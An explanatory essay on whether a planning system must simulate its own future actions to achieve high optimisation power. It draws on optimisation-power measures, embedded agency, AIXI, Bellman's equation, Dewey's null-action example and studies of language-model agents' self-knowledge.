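# Whether a planning system must simulate its own future actions to achieve high optimisation power

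## What planning, self-simulation and optimisation power mean

Planning means choosing actions by their predicted consequences, as route finders, chess programs, warehouse robots and people all do. A real planner is part of the world it plans for, although textbook theories usually place it outside, as a chess player is outside the board. Because the planner's later actions will affect what happens, predicting the world would seem to require predicting the planner, and the planner might seem to need a running model of its own decision-making to do that. It is an open question whether that follows, and whether a system must simulate itself in this way to steer the world strongly towards a goal.

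A thermostat, a fixed timetable and a forecasting program can each keep an office at 20 °C through a winter day. The thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It is a feedback controller, a device that sets its output from the measured gap between a variable and its target. The timetable needs no thermometer. In November an engineer works out that on a typical day the heater should run from five until seven and then for ten minutes in every hour, and a clock follows that schedule until spring, even when the windows are open. The forecasting program chooses a schedule before each day begins, using the weather forecast and a description of how fast the room loses heat. With one on-or-off choice per hour, there are 2²⁴ possible schedules, about 16.8 million. The program predicts the temperatures that some of them would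 produce and keeps the schedule with the best result.

What the program does is search: it generates candidate plans, evaluates them and chooses among them. The engineer searched as well, months earlier and perhaps on paper, but the clock does not. The program also contains a world model, an internal structure from which one can predict the consequences of events or actions. (Theorists disagree about whether a thermostat hides one too.)

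All these devices have a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation or history. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define an agent simply as a function from the history so far to the probabilities of the next action. They leave open what computes the function, which could be an algorithm or a human pushing buttons. So having a policy is different from representing one. For example, one sentence can fully describe the thermostat's policy, but the thermostat contains no such description.

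### Counting optimisation in bits

Optimisation power is how far a system pushes outcomes into a small, highly ranked part of what was possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. One needs a preference ordering over outcomes and some measure of how large the space of outcomes is. For an outcome x, the power in bits is

OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all possible outcomes).

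Each additional bit of optimisation power halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. If that share is 1 in 1,024, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

When some outcomes are more likely than others, the same essay replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the system does nothing. The result then depends heavily on the default. Suppose that an uncontrolled office is equally likely to end up in any of 32 temperature bands, and its owner wants one of them. A thermostat hitting that band counts as 5 bits of optimisation. In a mild week, when the office would be in the right band half the time anyway, the same thermostat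 producing the same temperature counts as 1 bit. A reader commenting on the essay argues that specifying the default distribution is more or less the whole problem, using the example of tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert.

A worse weakness of the measure is that a simple task can outscore almost anything if it runs for long enough. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. Suppose a thermostat runs for 1,000 intervals, spaced far enough apart that the uncontrolled temperature in one gives no information about the next. There are 32¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible temperature histories, and exactly one has the office in the right band every time, so a thermostat that achieves it scores 5,000 bits. If the owner ranks histories by how many intervals come out right, a thermostat that misses ten still scores about 4,870. Finding the single best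 of the 16.8 million heating schedules scores only 24 bits. The thermostat's score is counted over histories and the schedule's over schedules, so the totals depend on which space somebody chose to count over.

Within days, a commenter raised a purer version of this objection under Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). The commenter described a task of outputting ten million binary digits in which no two neighbouring digits differ. Only all zeros and all ones succeed, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, but is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the digit task looks trivial because a reader immediately sees the short program that solves it. Someone guessing at random, and able to learn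 only whether each guess succeeded, would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of the bit count as a measure of how small the target is, but not as a measure of how capable the system is, which Yudkowsky had not claimed it to be. He also granted that it is more natural to describe a system as optimising when it performs well on several problems, because with only one, describing the goal may be hardly shorter than describing the output.

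The number of bits also doesn't show whether the system or its designer did the optimising. Yudkowsky observes that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their optimising once, while the machine has to work through every game afresh. With the heating timetable, by contrast, the engineer did all the choosing and the clock does none, yet the office is just as warm. Yudkowsky first proposed dividing the bits by the resources used, but conceded in the follow-up post that this was "handwaving".

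### Why "high" power needs breadth

If a thermostat can score 5,000 bits, then the claim that high optimisation power requires self-simulation is trivially false when power is measured by bits alone. To be worth testing, the claim must specify the range of goals and environments in which the system performs. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation includes such a range, as does Legg and Hutter's, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also use chess as an example. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

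Legg and Hutter turn the idea into a formula. An agent with policy π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward the policy can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore weigh most. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the scale runs from the simplest reactive agents up to AIXI, Hutter's idealised optimal agent, although nobody can use the definition directly to evaluate a real system. For present purposes the useful feature is what the formula omits. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce it, without listing any that an agent must have. Demanding breadth does not smuggle planning in by definition.

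*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers two more practical measures. Robustness is the variety and size of disturbances a system can withstand and still reach its target. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will still get there after a shove, but not if a barrier blocks its path. With a competent robot tasked with getting the ball down, the barrier no longer matters. Retargetability is whether a tiny change to the system gives it a different target. Changing a few memory registers will give the robot a different goal, but no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else.

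The heating devices differ in both respects. A thermostat can compensate for an open window, and turning its dial gives it a new target temperature, but the dial can't make it minimise the electricity bill. The timetable can't adjust to an open window, and an engineer has to rewrite it for each new target. Changing only the forecasting program's scoring rule is enough to make it heat the office as cheaply as possible, provided its model includes the price of electricity.

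### Selection and control, map and territory

These comparisons are ambiguous about what counts as a "possible outcome". *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation, selection and control. A selection process can generate any element of its search space, get a score for it and try again, and only the final output counts. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly modifies a candidate solution and gradually settles on a good one. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies one path, and each correction changes which corrections it can make later.

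Bits mean something different for a selection process than for a controller. We can compare a selection process's output with a random draw from an explicit space, but for a controller we have to say what would have happened without it. Nobody observed those other histories for the thermostat, so its figure of 5,000 bits is only as reliable as the assumption about how an uncontrolled office behaves.

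The forecasting program is both a controller and a selection process. It controls the office, which goes through each day only once, by searching over schedules inside its model. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build very powerful controllers, and gives chess programs as an example. Such a system can be scored both on how good its chosen plan is according to the model and on what then happens. If the program had the wrong figure for heat loss, it could choose the schedule that scores best in its model, out of all 16.8 million, and still leave the office too cold.

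Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally. That usage excludes thermostats and also plants, which Demski thinks achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent target written down inside them. Using the word this way would settle much of the question about planning before anyone looked at a mechanism, while the wider usage, which counts control as optimisation, leaves it open. Demski is still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, and suggests that it may distinguish ways of analysing a system more than it distinguishes systems.

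John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, distinguishes searching through actual objects (the territory) from searching through a representation of them (a map). To find the heaviest rock that does not outweigh a reference weight, one can put rocks from a pile on a balance, compare each with the reference and with the best so far, and discard the losers. One can also weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, run the same comparisons on the numbers, and then fetch the winning rock. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first runs it on the territory and the second on a map. Wentworth classifies thermostats and missiles as working on the territory, and route planners as working on a map. The two distinctions mostly coincide, but evolution is an exception. It is selection because it tries out many genomes, but it tests them on living organisms, without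 a model.

Working on the territory requires fewer assumptions than working from a map. The balance only has to compare weights correctly, while the spreadsheet goes wrong if the scale drifts or somebody mislabels a rock. But a map can be reused, and Wentworth calls it "a capital investment". One can weigh the rocks before knowing the task, then use the same figures to find the lightest rock or a set that adds up to a given weight. Commenters objected that a map is also a physical thing, so the difference may be one of degree, and that a list of weights is no help if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock. The second objection is stronger, because a map serves many goals only if it records the properties those goals depend on.

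The demand for breadth therefore has some bearing on a system's internal structure, because a system that learns its goal late or has to serve many goals benefits from keeping a world model. But the model in Wentworth's argument represents things like rocks or streets, and nothing so far requires a model of the system doing the searching.

### Four grades of representing one's own actions

At the lowest grade, a system does not represent its actions at all. The thermostat belongs here, assuming it contains no hidden model. So does the timetable, although its list of switching times could be read as a description of its own future. The clock only executes the list and does not use any entry to predict anything.

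Action-conditioned prediction means predicting what would follow if a given action were taken, without predicting whether it will be taken. The forecasting program does this when it computes that heating from five until six would bring the office to 19 °C by seven. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) writes the environment model as ρ(e | h, a), the probability that percept e follows action a, given the history h of earlier actions and percepts. A planner can substitute any action for a, including one it will never take.

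Many current systems work at this grade. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) defines a world model as something that forecasts what will happen if the robot acts, and describes robots that search for the action sequence whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a language-model agent whose reasoning often includes a guess at how the computer will respond to its next command. In turns where the agent made an explicit guess, training raised the share of correct guesses from 69.9% to 78.3%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls this "mental simulation", which could mislead here because the agent simulates the computer's response, and the test did not measure whether it predicts its own later choices.

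Self-prediction concerns exactly those choices. It means predicting which actions the system itself will in fact take later, and Meulemans and colleagues write it as a self-model, ρ(a | h), the probability of the system's own next action given the history. A system with both models can assign a probability to a whole future by multiplying the two factors at each step:

ρ(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = ρ(a₁) · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · ρ(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

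With the environment model alone, half of these factors are missing. The system can still work out how good a plan would be, but not how likely it is to carry the plan out. Suppose the electricity supplier asks for tomorrow's expected consumption. The heating program could answer from a log in which the heater came on at five on 80% of past frosty mornings. A crude frequency table like this is enough for self-prediction. The table need not cover what heating does to a room, so a system could in principle predict its own actions without modelling their effects.

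Self-simulation is one way for a system to predict its own actions, by running a model of its own decision procedure. The heating program would do this by giving its planning routine the weather and room temperature expected at five tomorrow and noting which schedule came out. Unlike the log, this method could give a sensible answer for a kind of morning that has never occurred before, but each answer takes roughly as much computation as a full run of the planner.

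Accurate self-prediction is weak evidence of self-simulation, as a dispute about language models shows. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, and each did better than a different model trained to predict the same answers. They proposed self-simulation as the mechanism, meaning that the model internally works out its answer and then computes the property. Their evidence was only behavioural and came from simple tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival account, on which models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. The researchers who tested this account found no self-prediction advantage beyond that effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that, in the self-report tests it covers,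 a simple linear classifier using only the encoded input did as well as the model.

Whether a powerful planner must represent its own future actions depends on which grade of representation is meant. If action-conditioned prediction is enough, the requirement holds almost trivially for any system that compares its options by their predicted effects, though not for systems that never compare options. It is much harder to show that a planner must simulate itself. That requires showing that the planner needs to know what it will do as well as what it could do, and that it can't find this out with less computation than running its own decision procedure would take.

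## The argument that a planner inside the world must represent its own actions

The argument for self-representation combines what planning is with the fact that planners are physical things. It has four steps:

1. A planner chooses actions by their predicted consequences.
2. The consequences of an action depend on what else happens afterwards.
3. The planner is part of the world, so its own later actions are among the things that happen afterwards.
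4. An adequate forecast of an action's consequences therefore includes the planner's later actions.

The argument needs two more premises to show that strong optimisation requires self-simulation. One is that a planner can include its later actions in a forecast only by running a model of the procedure that will choose them. The other is that every strong optimiser plans.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

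*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to optimise. She is made of the same parts as everything else in it, and the action she chooses is "just another fact about the environment". Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent like Emmy must appear in its own world model, and that to make long-term plans it must be able to model how it will act later.

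Emmy is an embedded agent. Agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic" and Meulemans and colleagues call decoupled, stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the example of an agent whose actions cause an anvil to fall on its head. A decoupled agent would simply receive another observation, whereas a human would stop receiving observations.

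Alex Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* raises a related worry by comparing three designs for a self-driving car. If the engineers know the exact route and nothing will get in the way, they can hard-code every turn, which makes the car non-adaptive. An adaptive car follows fixed rules that respond to its sensors, such as moving slightly left when a vehicle comes too close on the right. A "two-level adaptive" car searches by simulating many plans for the next few seconds or minutes and picking one that gets it to its destination without a collision. The search is itself a feedback loop, in which an algorithm adjusts a plan until it works, and it runs inside the larger loop of car and traffic. Carrying out the plan changes what other drivers do, and therefore the situation from which the next search starts.

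Flint sees a problem here because the car is simulating a world that the simulation's own output will affect. In ordinary traffic the problem is manageable, because the simulation can take a candidate path as input and predict how other drivers would respond to it. For example, the driver of a van behind would see the car pull out and brake. The van driver can't see the search that picked the path, so the simulation can leave the search out. It does have to account for how long the search takes, since a car moving at 25 metres per second travels five metres during a search lasting a fifth of a second, but a single number in the model is enough for that.

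Another reason to include the planner in its own model is that it needs to know which hardware it controls. A description of a factory from no particular point of view could list every motor without specifying which ones respond to the planner's commands. To use the description, the planner has to mark which motors and sensors are its own. This is a kind of self-representation, but it does not involve predicting when the motors will run.

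### What being part of the world adds

The first premise alone gives us action-conditioned prediction, for Alexei as much as for Emmy.

Predicting which action one is about to choose is another matter, and it can get in the way of choosing. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. It then assigns probability zero to taking the $5. If it evaluates each option by the usual rule for conditional probability,

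P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) ÷ P(action),

then for the $5 it has to divide zero by zero. Humans handle such choices easily, and Demski and Garrabrant do not offer the case as a forecast of how machines will break down. They use it to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent that knows its own behaviour should evaluate the alternatives.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether agents can usefully predict their own choices while deliberating. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees with Wolfgang Spohn that assigning unconditional probabilities to one's own options plays no useful role in deliberation. James Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, replies that deliberating agents can hold beliefs about what they will do, and that such beliefs are essential to agency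 but play no part in making an action rational. On either view, a planner can compare its present options without predicting which one it will pick.

Later actions are different, because the value of a move now often depends on what the planner does next. But this is as true of a chess player, who sits outside the board, as it is of Emmy, since a knight sacrifice is good only if the player follows it up correctly. Later actions matter because the task has several steps, and decoupled agents face such tasks too.

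A planner inside the world has more to account for than one outside it. Its body can break, its thinking takes time, and other agents may respond to how it makes decisions as well as to what it does. But a model can cover the body and the thinking time without representing how the planner decides. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* formalises this distinction. Its basic world model has seven parts: four sets (environmental states, observations, internal states and actions) and three maps, which describe how the agent observes, how it interprets its observations, and how its actions change the environment. A separate version, "plus Self", adds the function that maps the agent's internal states to actions.

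An agent using the larger model can choose among decision functions instead of single actions. If it cares only about the environment, and its decision function matters only through the actions it causes, it behaves exactly as it would if it chose actions directly. Including the function in the model makes a difference when something else in the world depends on that function, such as a copy of the agent. According to the essay, the boundary between agent and environment is "part of the map, not the territory", but its tentative prediction is that a capable agent would keep functioning after discovering this, as humans did after learning that they were made of atoms.

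Treating one's own actions exactly like other events can make the world harder to learn. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of the idealised agent AIXI that models actions and percepts as one sequence and uses the same hypotheses to explain both. They prove that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it. For some action sequences, the probability that the model gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero. Standard AIXI takes its actions as given and keeps that probability above a fixed positive bound. This is a worst-case result, since no computer program can generate the harmful sequences and the agent itself might never produce one. Rescaling the model's probabilities also lets it learn any computable deterministic environment, whatever the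 actions. Still, the result counts against assuming that a planner always gains by including itself in its model of everything else.

### Later actions as options, predictions or summaries

A forecast can include the planner's later actions as options, without predicting which of them it will take. Even the theory of embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues built around self-prediction works this way when the agent plans in full. To find its best policy, their agent replaces every prediction from its self-model with a policy π that it is free to vary:

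ρ^π(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The agent then picks the policy π with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues remark that this best response "ignores the self-model", even if the self-model has become accurate through experience. Being embedded still affects the environment model, because the agent treats each action it takes as evidence about what kind of world it is in, including how similar agents will behave. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI also doesn't condition its predictions on its intended future decisions, though they consider this arguably short-sighted.

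A planner that treats its later actions as options assumes that it will later do what now looks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) opens with a case where that assumption fails. You are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to accept and be pleasant, and second best to decline. But if you accept, you will get drunk and ruin the day, which is the worst outcome. Philosophers disagree about what you ought to do, but if you consider only the best thing you could do after accepting, you will wrongly predict that you'll be pleasant.

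Suppose that going and behaving well is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and ruining the wedding is worth 0. If you would behave well with probability p, accepting is worth 10p, so it beats declining only if p is above 0.6. A planner that treats its later conduct as still open scores accepting at 10, so it accepts even when p is below 0.6. Self-prediction is necessary here because the ranking of the present options depends on later conduct, and the later self will not reliably follow the plan. It would be largely unnecessary if you could arrange for a friend to take you home before the bar opened. It is also unnecessary when later conduct adds the same amount to every option, since the ranking then stays the same.

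In the wedding example, p can be a rough estimate based on your behaviour at the last few parties, so you do not have to simulate the evening drink by drink. The argument therefore does not show that a planner must simulate itself. A success rate, a known limit or an estimate of how well things usually turn out from a given position can replace a detailed prediction of later decisions. Demski and Garrabrant say that long-term planners must model how they will act, but they also show how little detail this can take with the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city without planning each step they will walk. They want a theory of how an agent can trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do, since the future self may have learned things the present one doesn't know, and an exact self-model would have to be as big as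 the agent.

Self-prediction can also save work. Meulemans and colleagues describe a second kind of agent that considers each possible next action and uses its self-model to predict what it would do afterwards. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games (2025)* describes a related agent, Self-AIXI, as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a self-model and an environment model. It suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans but "do not know which strategy we will ultimately follow". These agents predict their own behaviour instead of searching over later actions, so a planner with enough computing power for the full search would not need self-prediction.

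### From planners to strong optimisers

Even if the argument were sound for planners, it would not apply to a strong optimiser that doesn't plan. Flint's first two cars can reach their destinations without forecasting anything, although the engineers who wrote the turns or the rules may have forecast a great deal. Flint also points to trees, which adapt robustly without, as far as anyone knows, running an internal search.

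One can reply that hard-coded turns and simple reactions work only in narrow conditions, and that a system with many goals in unfamiliar environments would have to plan. That is plausible for a car in a strange city, but it needs separate evidence. Flint observes that even a car that searches need not work out where the other vehicles are before planning around them. It could search over pairs, each combining an explanation for its sensor data with a plan. With 1,000 explanations and 1,000 plans, there would be a million pairs, and the car would have to keep all its past sensor data and redo much of its perception during the search. Separating perception from planning takes far less computation and memory, which is a good engineering reason to do it but doesn't prove that every capable system must.

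### Language-model agents and the Cartesian cut

It is not obvious which part of a language-model agent is the planner. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) describes these agents as two parts joined by a narrow channel of text. The learned core, a language model, writes plans and tool requests. An ordinary program called the runtime assembles each prompt, carries out the requests, stores memories, and enforces the permissions and the rules for retrying and stopping. The core has information about those rules only if the runtime includes them in its prompt. Sainburg and Weinreb call the boundary between the two parts a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body, although this boundary lies within the control system.

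The whole agent is part of the world, and its later actions affect how its plans turn out. Yet the core that writes the plans may have no model of the machinery that will determine those actions. Suppose a core plans forty tool calls inside a runtime that stops after twenty-five. It may predict each call's effect very well, but it will never make the last fifteen. To plan well it needs to know about the limit, and one line in the prompt would be enough to provide that information. So a planner can be part of the world without modelling itself as part of it, even where such a model would help.

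*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) reports a real case of this from a test of compaction, a process that shortens an agent's memory. When the record of a conversation grows too long, outside code pauses the agent, has another language model summarise the record, and replaces the record with the summary. Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message would trigger compaction, then asked the agent whether it had experienced it. The agent correctly explained what compaction was but said that it hadn't happened. It could also describe the summary in front of it, but insisted that this was a briefing supplied at the start of the conversation. After Waites added the number of compactions so far to the prompt, the same model answered correctly.

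This is one informal test, and it concerned the agent's past rather than its plans, but the same gap in knowledge could spoil a plan. An agent that expects to remember everything has no reason to save an important instruction before a long task, and it may stop following that instruction after compaction. Waites suggests letting the agent or the user "pin" a document so that it survives compaction word for word. An agent that knows its memory will shrink has a reason to pin a document, even if it doesn't simulate what it will think afterwards.

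Sainburg and Weinreb attribute several weaknesses of current agents to the cut. Small changes to a prompt's format can alter their behaviour, and a core trained mostly on records of human work may misjudge what it can accomplish or recover from with its particular tools. They also expect the cut to weaken. As developers train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, the models learn to choose tools, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which the runtime used to handle. This moves control into the core, but the core may not represent what it has learned. For example, a model could learn to finish its work within twenty-five calls without being able to predict that it will do so.

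## Planners that treat their future actions as free choices

The standard planning methods in computer science represent a planner's later actions as options, not as predictions. This works well as long as the planner takes the option its search rated best when it reaches each one.

### Tree search

Suppose a delivery robot in a lobby can turn left or right. The right-hand corridor has a single exit and earns 5 points. The left-hand corridor ends at a door, which is unlocked three times out of four. Pushing an unlocked door earns 8 points, pushing a locked one earns 0, and turning back earns 2 in either case. The robot can see whether the door is locked once it gets there.

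A tree search begins at the present state and uses an action-conditioned model to list the results of each possible action, then the results of each action that could follow, and so on. It then works back from the ends of the branches, taking the highest value where the robot has a choice and an average weighted by probability where chance decides. An unlocked door is therefore worth 8 and a locked one 2, so the left-hand corridor is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 2 = 6.5. That is more than the alternative's 5, so the robot turns left. Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and maxima expectimax.

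If the robot had to commit to "turn left and push" while still in the lobby, the plan would be worth only ¾ × 8 = 6. Choosing after seeing the door adds the extra half point. So the tree represents the later choice in some detail, including what the robot will know at that point, but doesn't describe whatever will make that choice. The planner gets the payoffs of pushing and turning back from the model and takes the higher one.

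With two actions and two chance outcomes per step, a search tree has 4¹⁰ branches after ten steps, or about a million. Practical programs therefore stop at some depth and estimate the value of each unfinished branch.

### Model predictive control

Engineers often use model predictive control. As Zhu (2026) describes it in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a controller plans over a limited horizon, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. The office heating program could work like this with a six-hour horizon. It would compare the 64 possible on-or-off schedules, follow the best one for an hour, read the thermometer and start again. It needs to model how the office responds to heating, but not which schedule it will pick next time.

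The controller carries out only the first hour of each six-hour plan, then replans. If someone opens a window at six, the heating at seven will differ from the five o'clock plan, so the plan is a poor prediction of the controller's behaviour. But the plan includes the later hours only to show what the first hour makes possible, and mistakes in them do little harm if replanning leads to something at least as good.

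Replanning can make things worse. Suppose the boiler needs descaling, every seven-day plan must include the job once, and the controller scores a plan slightly higher if the job comes later. Each morning the best plan puts the descaling on day seven. The controller carries out only the first day before planning again, so the job is always postponed and the boiler never gets descaled. A fixed deadline would help, as would predicting that tomorrow's planning will postpone the job again, but planning further ahead would not.

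### AIXI

Model predictive control relies on somebody to provide a model or a way of learning one. AIXI considers every computable environment at once. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line:

aₖ = arg max_(aₖ) Σ_(oₖrₖ) … max_(aₘ) Σ_(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents a possible world. U is a universal computer, which runs q with AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations o and rewards r. The last sum covers all the programs that would produce what AIXI has observed so far, followed by one particular future. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until AIXI's life ends at step m. The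 rest is the robot's calculation on a much larger scale. It averages over the last observation and reward, picks the best last action, averages over the observation and reward before that, and continues back to the present.

AIXI's future actions appear in this formula only as inputs to q and under the max signs. No term gives the probability that AIXI will choose a particular action. Hutter describes AIXI as planning its whole life through "a deep expectimax tree search". He leaves open whether it is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm.

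*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, so the best possible agent by that measure does not need to predict its own choices. This is strong evidence that high optimisation power does not require self-simulation, but only for agents outside their environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the programs it considers can contain an exact copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as the formal model of their video-game player Alexei for much the same reason.

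Approximations to AIXI for small environments can run on ordinary computers. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Bellman's equation

Tree search and AIXI both rely on a principle that the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s. To find the best plan, one can work out the best course from each later state and then choose the action that leads to the best combination of immediate reward and later prospects. Written for the value Q of taking action a in state s, Bellman's equation is

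Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max_(a′) Q(s′, a′) ],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount factor, which is below 1 if the planner prefers early reward. Solving this equation gives the best action in every state, which the planner could then store as a rule and follow without searching.

The max stands for the planner's own later choice. It gives the right value only if the later self can carry out the best action, can work out which action that is, and still wants the same results. For a planner with policy π, the equation that holds in every case is

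Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Σ_(a′) π(a′ | s′) · Q^π(s′, a′) ],

which weights each later action by the probability that the planner will take it. This version requires self-prediction. If the planner always takes the best action, however, the two equations give the same values. A fully reliable planner therefore loses nothing by leaving itself out of its model, and the more its later conduct departs from the best, the more it may lose.

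### Dewey's null-action example

Daniel Dewey's *World-models containing self-models* describes a planner that loses a lot of reward. The planner performs a task in episodes, and the environment resets after each one. It learns an action-conditioned model of states and rewards and chooses actions by tree search. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the planner to take a useless null action at every step for the rest of the episode.

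Suppose an episode has ten steps, an ordinary action earns 1 point and a null action earns 0. The special action works only once and earns 5. If the system uses it at step k, it has already earned k − 1 points and will earn nothing more, so its total is k + 4. But the tree search treats ordinary actions as still available afterwards, so it calculates a total of 9 + 5 = 14 points whichever step the system uses the special action on.

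| When the system uses the special action | Reward the search expects | Reward the system gets |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Step 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Step 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Step 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

If the planner has any preference for early reward, it uses the special action first and gets 5 points, half of what it would have earned by never using that action. For example, if it discounts rewards by 1% per step, it values using the special action first at 13.56 points and using it last at 13.22. Without such a preference, it has no reason to favour one timing over another until the last step, and it gets about 6 points on average if it breaks each tie with a coin toss. A planner that predicts the forced null actions waits until step ten and gets 14.

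More experience of the same kind won't correct the mistake. The model correctly learns which state follows the special action and what null actions do in that state. It never learns that null actions will follow, because it takes actions as given. Its data also contain no ordinary actions in that state, so it has to estimate their reward there from the rewards they produced earlier.

Dewey proposes learning a second model, which predicts the next state from the current state alone. To evaluate an action, the system uses the first model for one step and the second for every later step. The second model learns from what actually happened, so it implicitly includes the system's own behaviour. It predicts zeros after the special action, so acting first is now worth only 5.

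A model of this kind depends on past behaviour, which may not have been very good. Suppose the system has tried the special action enough to know its effects, but has usually taken ordinary actions throughout. At step seven, continuing with ordinary actions is worth 4 more points, so the special action looks better for the first time. The system uses it and ends with 11 points. It then no longer reaches step eight with the special action unused, so its prediction for that step goes out of date. If it sometimes waits by accident, it can learn that it would use the special action at step eight too, which makes waiting at step seven worth 1 + 5 = 6 points. The same process can then delay the special action to step nine and finally to step ten. Dewey notes that once the self-model is good enough, this procedure is effectively a tree search.

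In the discussion below the post, Jessica Taylor objected that the second model predicts the world by ignoring the agent, so the system can't reason from its own code to the effects of that code. Dewey replied that the system was meant to learn a model of the world that includes a model of itself, and agreed that a detailed self-model could take a lot of computation. Taylor is right that the second model doesn't support this kind of reasoning, but the system doesn't need it in the null-action example. It only has to predict that null actions follow the special action, which it can learn from a record of what happened.

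### Recording commands instead of executed actions

A system can solve the null-action example without a self-model if it records the commands it issues instead of the actions the environment carries out. Suppose that after using the special action, the system still issues the command for an ordinary action, but the environment carries out a null action. A system that records the null action learns nothing about its loss of control, while one that records the command learns that ordinary commands earn nothing in this state. Its tree search then gives the correct value of k + 4 for using the special action at step k, so it waits until the end to use it. The system still assumes, correctly, that it can choose any command.

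*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses environments that can change an agent's action after the agent chooses it. The paper proves that when Bellman's equation uses executed actions, it has the same solution as it would if the environment never changed the agent's actions. An agent that follows this solution won't avoid damaging itself.

They illustrated this with a small grid on which an agent can drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking it earns a little reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. After 100 million training steps, an agent trained by Q-learning, which is based on Bellman's equation, headed for the whisky. An agent trained by an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward, avoided it. Evolution strategies predict neither the environment nor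 the agent, so a system can learn to protect itself without predicting its own behaviour.

According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning would also learn to avoid the whisky if it observed the action the agent chose, before that action was changed. This works only when the change depends on the chosen action. If the change depends on other parts of the policy, such as what the agent would have done elsewhere on the grid, choosing a given action has no fixed effect for a model to learn.

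AIXI already treats its actions as commands, which are inputs to the program q. A world in which its limbs stop responding to those commands is just another program, so AIXI could learn to save the special action for last.

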